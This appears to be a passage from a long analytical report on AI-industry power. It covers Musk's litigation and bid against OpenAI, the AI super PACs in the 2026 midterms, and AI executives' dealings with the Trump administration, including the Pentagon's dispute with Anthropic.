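Musk's supporters can cite this exchange as evidence that his last position in 2017 was that OpenAI should stay a charity unless he ran it, while OpenAI's lawyers can point to the previous six weeks, when he was arguing over how large a majority he should own. Both readings fit the emails. Musk evidently had no objection in principle to a for-profit OpenAI, but that doesn't mean he agreed to one led by somebody else and financed by Microsoft.

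In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged into Tesla, whose revenue was meant to pay for computing that might rival Google's. The merger would also have put OpenAI's researchers inside a company he already ran, so he would not have had to win a dispute over seats on a new board. Tesla had other shareholders and directors, but no charitable mission. OpenAI's other leaders turned him down, and he left its board on 21 February. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own work on AI.

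Musk had no contract and no shares, so his best means of pressure was withholding future donations. In December he was still predicting failure, writing, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He was roughly right about the cost, but OpenAI could raise the money from others. It created its capped-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion, about 26 times Musk's total donations.

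That March, Altman showed Musk a draft press release about the subsidiary. Musk asked him to say explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it. Seven years later, this exchange looked bad for Musk, because it showed he had known about the for-profit company, yet he had not sued.

### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI an offer of $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit, which still controlled the business. The bidders were xAI and investors including Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital and Ari Emanuel, the head of the entertainment company Endeavor. Musk said he wanted to return OpenAI to open-source, safety-focused work. A successful bid would also have given Musk, who owned xAI, control of a second frontier lab.

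The timing of Musk's offer mattered because OpenAI had announced two months earlier that it planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business. A charity has to get a fair price for giving up something so valuable, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object if it didn't. There was no obvious way to price control of OpenAI, but Musk's public offer gave the attorneys general a figure for comparison. They could ask why the charity should accept less from its own managers than from Musk.

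Suppose OpenAI was worth $300 billion and had intended to give the nonprofit $40 billion in shares, or about 13% of the company. Matching Musk's offer would have raised the nonprofit's stake to about 32%. Employees and investors would have had to give up another $57.4 billion in shares, even though Musk had spent only legal fees. A rejected bid could therefore make the restructuring much more expensive, or delay it while people argued over the price.

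The board rejected the offer unanimously on 14 February. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI wasn't for sale and called the bid an attempt to disrupt a competitor. At an ordinary listed company, Musk could have taken a high offer to the shareholders, as he in effect did when he bought Twitter in 2022. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors could turn down any price if they thought a sale would damage the mission.

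Two days before the rejection, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board dropped its plan to convert. OpenAI's lawyers replied that this proved the bid had never been real. In April, OpenAI countersued, alleging that Musk had tried to harm it through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets", as Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* reported. That August the judge let the counterclaims proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025), but she hasn't decided whether they are true.

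The condition doesn't prove much by itself. Someone who sincerely wanted to stop the conversion and someone who only wanted to hold up a rival would both have been happy to withdraw once it stopped. The stronger argument for OpenAI is that Musk gained from the bid whether or not anyone accepted it.

It's hard to tell whether the offer raised the price. After the October restructuring, the nonprofit had a stake valued at about $130 billion and kept the power to appoint the board, a power Musk's group would also have bought. But OpenAI's valuation had risen steeply since the offer, and the two attorneys general were pressing for better terms anyway.

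### Too late to sue

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June, a day before a hearing, and filed a new one in federal court in August. By November it had 26 claims, including racketeering, and Microsoft was a defendant. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed about half of the claims before trial and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on.

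Gonzalez Rogers did let the most important claim go to a jury. Musk argued that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She thought the evidence for these conditions was unclear but good enough for a trial. OpenAI's lawyers said the donations were unconditional. Musk dropped his fraud claims on the Friday before jury selection, Fortune (2026) reported, leaving only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

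Musk asked for Altman's removal, an end to the for-profit structure, and up to $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. Winning could have crippled his own lab's main competitor, but it wouldn't have given him any votes at OpenAI.

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes her saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. The related claim against Microsoft also failed.

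The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The first two dates fit time limits of three and two years, counted back from the federal lawsuit in August 2024. The third is three years before Musk added Microsoft to the case. OpenAI had announced both the for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's investment in 2019, before any of these dates.

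Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop if they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable purpose. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He's right that no court has approved what OpenAI did. But time limits also protect people who relied on the arrangement while nobody was challenging it, and by 2026 thousands of employees and investors had relied on it. The attorneys general could also protect the charity, and Peter Molk, a law professor quoted by Metz and Rocha in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*, thought the trial evidence could give them a reason to look at OpenAI's structure again.

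### What is still in court

Musk announced an appeal the day after the verdict, but he couldn't normally file one while other parts of the case were unfinished, so he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the two claims he had lost. By mid-August she hadn't granted it and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal, according to the legal site Mondaq. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. One of his companies has gone to the appeals court in a different case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A judge dismissed that case in June because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal anything, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

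The remaining claims in the main case are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI stopped its investors from funding rivals and shut competitors out through exclusive technology and computing deals with Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers said in June that she doubted these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments before ruling. According to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026), Musk appears to be the only private litigant to have attacked the big AI alliances so broadly. Most of the exclusivity he complains about ended when Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement. He could still seek damages for the earlier years, but he would have to explain how xAI raised so much money if investors weren't free to fund it.

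OpenAI's counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects are also pending. Musk and xAI formally denied them on 10 August. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that on 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor to try to mediate a settlement of everything at once, and ordered both sides to send people with full authority to settle. If the talks fail, Proctor will help her manage the antitrust claims. No settlement had been announced by late November.

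A second antitrust case will probably reach a jury sooner. In August 2025 xAI and X, Musk's social media company, sued OpenAI and Apple in Texas over the decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The trial against OpenAI is due to start on 15 March 2027 and last three or four days, unless the judge accepts OpenAI's argument that the iPhone deal was never exclusive.

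### Which barriers did the work?

OpenAI's legal form mattered most in 2025, when it let the directors refuse a very large offer without consulting anyone. In 2017, the nonprofit would have done little to stop Musk if Sutskever and Brockman had agreed to his terms. All the founders were ready to move the work into a company with shares, and Musk had already registered one.

Their refusal therefore mattered more, and they were able to refuse because they were hard to replace. Musk could pay for chips, but he needed people who knew how to use them. Even so, the refusal might not have lasted if nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI. Other donors kept it going until 2019. After that, Microsoft's money came with conditions, but none of them made one person the majority owner and chief executive. A lab with only one possible backer would have found it much harder to refuse.

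The time limits protected OpenAI's restructuring and its management, but did not affect Musk's own attempts to take control. They would have helped OpenAI just as much if every accusation against Altman were true. After 2018, fewer people could stop Altman, and the board failed when it tried to in 2023.

### A lab of his own

None of these barriers could prevent Musk from starting another AI company. He founded xAI in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI, later combined it with X, and sold it to SpaceX in February 2026 in a deal that valued the whole group at about $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*. He is SpaceX's chief executive and holds more than 80% of the votes, which gives him more control than he asked for at OpenAI in 2017, and he has no co-founders who could refuse him.

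Because Musk started late, he lost several years and had to spend a great deal of money, but xAI didn't have to rediscover everything. At the trial, Musk was asked whether xAI had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. He said this was common practice in the industry and that xAI had "partly" done it.

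## What has the AI industry's election money bought?

Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 US midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. About half supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Musk has political interests well beyond AI, so his spending is a poor guide to what AI companies can get from elections.

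Two smaller networks are more informative because they spent on a single issue, AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of separate state laws. Public First wants stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws. Both draw money from people inside AI labs and from outside donors. Their spending is lawful influence, and voters were free to ignore it.

### How the networks work

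Both networks use super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. A super PAC has to name its donors, but if a donor is a nonprofit, the nonprofit usually doesn't have to say where it got the money.

Leading the Future's main super PAC collects donations and passes most of them to two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Each affiliate got $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements. It spent more than $5 million in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas that autumn, and its Ohio advertisements praised data centres without endorsing a candidate, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*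 (2026).

Much of the Public First network's money starts at its nonprofit, Public First Action, which gave nearly $10 million in the same quarter to Jobs and Democracy, the network's super PAC for Democrats. Another super PAC, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans. Tax rules prevent this type of nonprofit from making election work its main activity, which usually means spending less than half of its money on that work.

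The candidate advertisements often don't mention AI. One praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). A voter who liked that advertisement wasn't endorsing any AI policy, but the candidate could find out who had paid for it.

Transfers between committees make total spending easy to overstate. Leading the Future's main super PAC had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Adding the affiliates' advertising to those transfers would count the same dollars twice.

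The reports also disagree about how much the super PAC received. Libnanews gives $75.98 million and Truthdig about $125.79 million. Truthdig lists $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so it probably counted the same $50 million twice. Removing the duplicate leaves about $75.79 million, close to the Libnanews figure.

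### The crypto industry's model

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against candidates who wanted stricter rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. It helped to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto (Fortune, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been its spokesman.

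Threatening to spend against legislators works best if the super PAC rarely has to do it. Suppose it spends $8 million defeating one legislator, and 50 others then decide not to regulate AI because they believe the same could happen to them. The super PAC has influenced 51 people for about $157,000 each.

A network therefore gains from looking rich. In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). That is far more than its main super PAC ever reported receiving. Some of the difference may be gifts to the nonprofit or pledges that donors hadn't yet paid. Public First benefited in a similar way. For about two months, news reports assumed that it could spend a $20 million gift from Anthropic on elections, and neither Public First nor Anthropic corrected them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s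 donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden this.

### Who paid?

Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future's main super PAC about two-thirds of its money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave most of the rest, $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz also holds a large stake in OpenAI, so the network's main outside donor is an investor in the lab that its main insider donor helps run. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, also sits on Meta's board. Smaller donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

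OpenAI says that it has never given money to a super PAC and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), it also says that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations. Transformer objects, in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that this omits the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, in setting up the network. If that is right, OpenAI was closer to the network than the donor list suggests, but that wouldn't show that the company chose which candidates to support.

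Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two instalments. Transformer found a restriction on the first $20 million, but the gift could still indirectly support election spending because money is partly interchangeable. If the nonprofit was going to spend $20 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gift freed the same amount from other donors for elections. The gift could also raise the legal limit on its election spending, since under the usual reading of the tax rules, a nonprofit that spends $20 million on education can spend almost another $20 million on elections.

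Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. This side's outside donors are harder to identify because so much of the money passed through the nonprofit.

Both sets of donors have a financial interest in the result. Andreessen Horowitz's companies would save money if they didn't have to follow different rules in each state. Anthropic could gain from rules that cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic. Donors on either side may also sincerely believe in the policies they are paying to promote.

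Meta set up its own super PAC for state politics in 2025, the American Technology Excellence Project. Its aims include countering state regulation of AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes and its cash, so he can fund the PAC without an outside patron. The totals below exclude Meta's spending.

### What happened in November

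Bloomberg's report gives these results for the two networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to pass their own |
| Money from lab insiders | Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and lab employees |
| Money from outsiders | Andreessen Horowitz and other investors | Largely undisclosed |
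| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Federal filings from before the election show only about half of the combined $117 million as direct spending on candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyses those filings, and *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises the findings. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and, by 26 October, another $8.5 million on the general election. The remainder probably includes issue advertising, state races and spending in the final days.

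Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted. One was Mississippi's Senate race, where the network supported the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. The Associated Press called the race for her Democratic opponent, Scott Colom, on 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (2026). Bloomberg didn't identify the other race, so the network's final total is either 41 or 42.

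### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future saw 85% of its candidates elected, against 59% of Public First's, but this doesn't show that its money had more effect, because it gave to many candidates who were likely to win anyway. If 40 of its 48 candidates had safe seats and all of them won, for example, it would reach 85% with only one win among the other eight.

Those numbers are invented, but the pattern they show is roughly right. Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report that the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* summarises. Only 31% of the network's general-election spending up to 26 October went to competitive races.

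The most expensive of these was in South Carolina. Committees in or close to the network spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

Graham's defeat doesn't show that the money was useless either. Democrats gained at least eight Senate seats in a year when voters were unhappy about the cost of living and a war in Iran, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). Her campaign had other problems too, including a primary debate in which she froze when asked about Taiwan, according to Egger's *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers*. The network entered the race because she was in trouble, and she might have lost by more without its help.

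Money may matter more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels to choose between candidates. In a safe district, the primary also effectively decides who goes to Congress. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. The network spent $877,000 on advertisements for Aaron Flint, who beat Al Olszewski by 30 points in a Republican primary in Montana. Trump's endorsement of Flint could explain much of that margin, and Flint lost the general election in November.

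### The Bores primary

The two networks backed opposite sides when Alex Bores, a New York legislator, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which requires frontier labs to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, by roughly 39% to 35%.

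Bores lost with nearly twice as much AI money on his side, but this doesn't show that attacks work better than support. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also spent $10 million for Lasher, which brought the totals to about $18 million on Lasher's side and $15 million on Bores's. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and was already the favourite.

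The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Calvin sides with Bores, and most candidates become better known during a campaign, so the rise in the polls doesn't prove that the attacks helped.

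Leading the Future didn't get a congressman who opposed AI regulation. Lasher pledged to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either set of companies (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). But the network did show other politicians how expensive it could make their next election.

### What research says about campaign money

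Candidates who spend more tend to win more often, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt tried to isolate the effect of spending by looking at House races in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once. He compared how the vote changed when their spending changed, and found that extra spending had a very small effect on the vote.

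In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left others alone. Their best estimate of the contact's average effect on how people voted in general elections was zero. They found some persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, which fits Leading the Future's decision to concentrate on primaries. But most of the experiments tested leaflets, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of spending millions of dollars on television advertising in a single district.

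The same two researchers have better evidence that donors get access. In an experiment published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters who had given money to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew the supporters were donors. A network that spends $1 million on a representative's election can probably expect a meeting, though that is much less than a vote.

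Contributing to safe candidates can make sense even if the money doesn't affect the election result, because it may still buy a hearing from someone who will be in Congress for years. The sums are also small next to the possible gain. Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million is tiny compared with what a favourable federal law could be worth to the companies it invests in.

### Did the money change any laws?

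Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them not to regulate AI without consulting the industry, and Public First was promising to support those who did regulate it. If the warning worked, some legislators dropped bills or never wrote them, which election results would not show.

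The AI industry's election money has had little visible effect on the law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported, but the Senate removed it before Leading the Future existed. More than a year later, after the midterms, the networks were still arguing over whether Congress should override the states. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 despite its author's defeat. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the push for state AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

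The industry didn't need a super PAC to defeat Wiener's first major AI safety bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, before either network had formed. To test whether the money deters legislators from introducing AI bills, a researcher would have to compare how many they introduced before and after August 2025, and whether the number fell more where the networks were active. Without such a comparison, observers may wrongly credit the money for the failure of bills that would have failed anyway.

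Some politicians accepted the industry's help but still disagreed with it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Others are closer to the group's position, including Jimmy Panetta of California, who stresses American innovation and competitiveness.

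The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes. That rule helps Leading the Future block a strict federal law, since it needs only 41 senators on its side. But the network's main goal is to override state laws, which would also require an act of Congress, so the rule makes that goal harder to reach. If Congress does nothing, the states can keep regulating.

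Laws like the RAISE Act also matter for the risk of a power grab, because an insider planning one would want to disclose as little as possible about how his lab tests its systems. Donors who got such a law repealed would make his task easier, even if they only wanted to save companies money. So far the state laws have survived.

### The backlash

By election day the industry had become a liability for many candidates. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another, 56% said AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The second figure probably overstates how many votes the issue changed, since people often call a topic important when a pollster raises it. When the polling firm Blue Rose Research measured the importance of 39 issues earlier in the year, AI came 29th.

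Data centres caused more immediate trouble, because people could see them and blamed them for higher electricity bills. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them. Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers* reports that a super PAC controlled by Trump attacked a Democrat for supposedly welcoming them, although Trump had praised them for months. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made opposition to data centres central to his campaign and returned to the Senate. Fairshake, which spent $166 million in 2026, had helped to remove him two years earlier.

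Leading the Future also lost donors. It had said the Brockmans would give another $25 million in early 2026, but the money never arrived. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reports that in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Many employees had seen his earlier gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. Bloomberg links his withdrawal to anger after the Bores race, but he sent the message nearly two weeks before the primary, about ten days after OpenAI's statement of 1 June.

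In July some of OpenAI's employees pooled more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. Their gift was less than 1% of what Brockman had already given, but staff pressure seems to have helped stop a payment more than a hundred times the size of their gift. OpenAI's employees had played a large part in bringing Sam Altman back in 2023, and Brockman had good reason to avoid another fight with them. Andreessen Horowitz doesn't depend on those employees in the same way, and it remained the network's largest donor.

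Conway, the only Democratic donor whom Leading the Future had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again. About a hundred Democratic campaign workers had already urged their party's leaders to refuse Leading the Future's money, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). After the election, the Democratic National Committee said that candidates in its 2028 presidential primary debates must promise to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and nonprofits. The committee can't stop the groups from running them, and Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028.

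## What do AI owners gain and risk by allying with a president?

A president can quickly appoint a regulator, steer a contract or drop a lawsuit to help a donor, who might otherwise wait years for a sympathetic Congress to change a law. The president can also use these powers against a former ally. The best-documented alliance of this kind is between Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who was already an insider, running xAI, when he became Trump's patron.

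### Musk's money and his government job

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent almost $300 million supporting him, according to Guardian figures cited in Proto Thema's *Μέγας χορηγός των Ρεπουμπλικανών ο Μασκ*. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending and staff. Only Congress can create a federal department, so DOGE was a renamed White House technology unit with teams inside other agencies.

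Elon Musk worked in the Trump administration as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of work a year. He could keep his companies, but a criminal law barred him from working on government matters that affected his finances.

The extent of Musk's authority was never clear. In February a White House official told a court under oath that Musk was only an adviser and couldn't make government decisions. In March Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. By then DOGE's teams had gained access to payment and personnel systems at several agencies, and the administration had largely dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency. A federal judge in Maryland found that Musk had probably exercised powers at USAID that only a properly appointed officer may hold. An appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later.

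Officials did what Musk wanted because they expected Trump to support him. When cabinet secretaries complained in March, Trump told them that they would decide whom to dismiss and Musk would advise. Musk had no official power of his own with which to resist.

### What did his companies get?

Several government decisions helped Musk's companies in 2025. In February the Justice Department dropped a lawsuit accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees. In April the Space Force awarded SpaceX launches worth about $5.9 billion. In June the Commerce Department rewrote the rules of a $42 billion broadband programme so that satellite services such as SpaceX's Starlink could compete more easily with fibre. Trump also nominated Jared Isaacman, a businessman who had paid for and flown on two SpaceX missions, to run NASA.

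None of this proves that Musk received favours. The launch competition began before the election, and two rivals won launches worth more than $7 billion in the same round. The Commerce Department published its broadband rules on 6 June, a day after Trump and Musk fell out, so the rules probably didn't depend on their friendship. The decision to drop the lawsuit is harder to explain without the alliance, though the new administration was also abandoning other civil rights cases.

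In April 2025, Democratic staff on a Senate subcommittee estimated that Musk's companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal investigations and lawsuits when Trump took office, and argued that Musk's position could help him escape it. The estimate doesn't show which cases the government dropped because of Musk. The White House said Musk would step aside from any conflict of interest, which left him largely responsible for identifying conflicts. Musk said that SpaceX's staff, not he, applied for its contracts, and that the public could see what DOGE was doing.

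Musk's alliance with Trump had limits even before it broke down. The Securities and Exchange Commission continued its lawsuit against Musk through 2025 over his late disclosure of a stake in Twitter. Trump's main tax and spending bill ended a $7,500 tax credit for electric car buyers that had helped Tesla.

### The break of June 2025

Musk left the government on 30 May 2025. The next day Trump withdrew Isaacman's nomination, and a few days later Musk called the tax bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would increase the deficit. On 5 June Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that Trump would have lost the election without him. He also said SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking crews to the International Space Station, but he took this back within hours.

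Tesla's shares fell 14% that day, cutting its market value by about $150 billion. Two days later Trump warned of "very serious consequences" if Musk paid for Democratic campaigns against Republicans who had supported the bill.

Both men backed away from their biggest threats. Musk announced a new political party in July but never built one. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Also in July, the Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

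Trump had the stronger political position. He got his bill passed, and Musk had already spent the money that might have bought influence over it, so Musk could only offer future donations or threaten to withhold them. Musk's companies were safer than he was, because the government needed SpaceX's rockets. But he couldn't withdraw the rockets without wrecking his own business.

### The alliance resumes

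Trump nominated Isaacman again in November 2025, and the Senate confirmed him the next month. Musk resumed political spending on an even larger scale, with $276 million between July and mid-October 2026, according to de Guzman's *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (2026). On 8 October Trump gave Musk the National Medal of Science. Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang, Satya Nadella and other technology leaders also received honours at the event, according to a photo caption in Neal's *Musk's Jaw-Dropping Secret Scramble to Save Trump Exposed* (2026).

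Musk received a more useful appointment on 30 September, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a review of emerging military technology, and named him one of its three leaders. The other two are Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. All three work under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Musk could therefore help recommend what the armed forces should buy while running companies that sell to them.

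Three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging that the project breaks a law requiring advisory committees to hold open meetings and have balanced membership. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the Pentagon on 23 November to preserve the project's records. The Pentagon had called the order unnecessary because it was already keeping them. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the project, says taking part gives nobody an advantage in winning contracts. The court hasn't yet ruled on whether the project is legal.

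Alex Gibney, who directed a documentary about Musk, told Salon (*Musk's midterm meddling reeks of desperation*, 2026) that Musk was paying for military contracts and for protection from Democratic investigations into DOGE. The timing of the donations and appointments can't prove this allegation about his motives. Musk also had a more ordinary reason to give, which Libertad Digital's *Elon Musk dona 400 millones de euros a la campaña republicana* (2026) points out: SpaceX and Tesla could expect heavier regulation and taxes under a Democratic Congress.

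### Investors in office and gifts from companies

Some AI investors got government posts that gave them more direct influence over policy than a donor has. Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for him, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior AI policy adviser. Sacks sold many of his investments, and the White House gave him ethics waivers for others. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 449 AI-related investments that he still held and that his policies could help. His spokeswoman said the conflict-of-interest claims were false and he had followed the rules.

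Sacks helped write policies that favoured light regulation, and he pressed for limits on state AI laws. Both suited many AI companies. But before he appointed Sacks, Trump had already promised to repeal his predecessor's AI rules, and he might have adopted similar policies without him. An adviser like Sacks also serves only as long as the president wants him.

Donations gave companies less influence over decisions. Sam Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave the same amount. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in 2025, in addition to their donation to Leading the Future.

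Nvidia's donation didn't protect it for long. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Nvidia said would cost it up to $5.5 billion. In August Trump agreed to allow sales if the government received 15% of the revenue. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied him in person, so access may have helped, but the government still decided whether Nvidia could sell the chip to China.

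### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

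Trump got a public agreement on AI safety without asking Congress for a law. The companies could show voters and legislators that they accepted some oversight, without facing legal penalties if they broke their promises. An auditor might find problems that outsiders would miss, including signs that an insider was misusing a lab's AI. But a president who doesn't want to enforce the agreement can ignore a breach, and an official who wants something else from a company could use a breach to pressure it.

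Signing also didn't repair Anthropic's relationship with the Defense Department. Four days earlier, an appeals court had upheld the department's decision to treat the company as a security risk.

### Anthropic refuses, and the Pentagon retaliates

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

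According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. Although that designation would treat Anthropic as too dangerous to use, he also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

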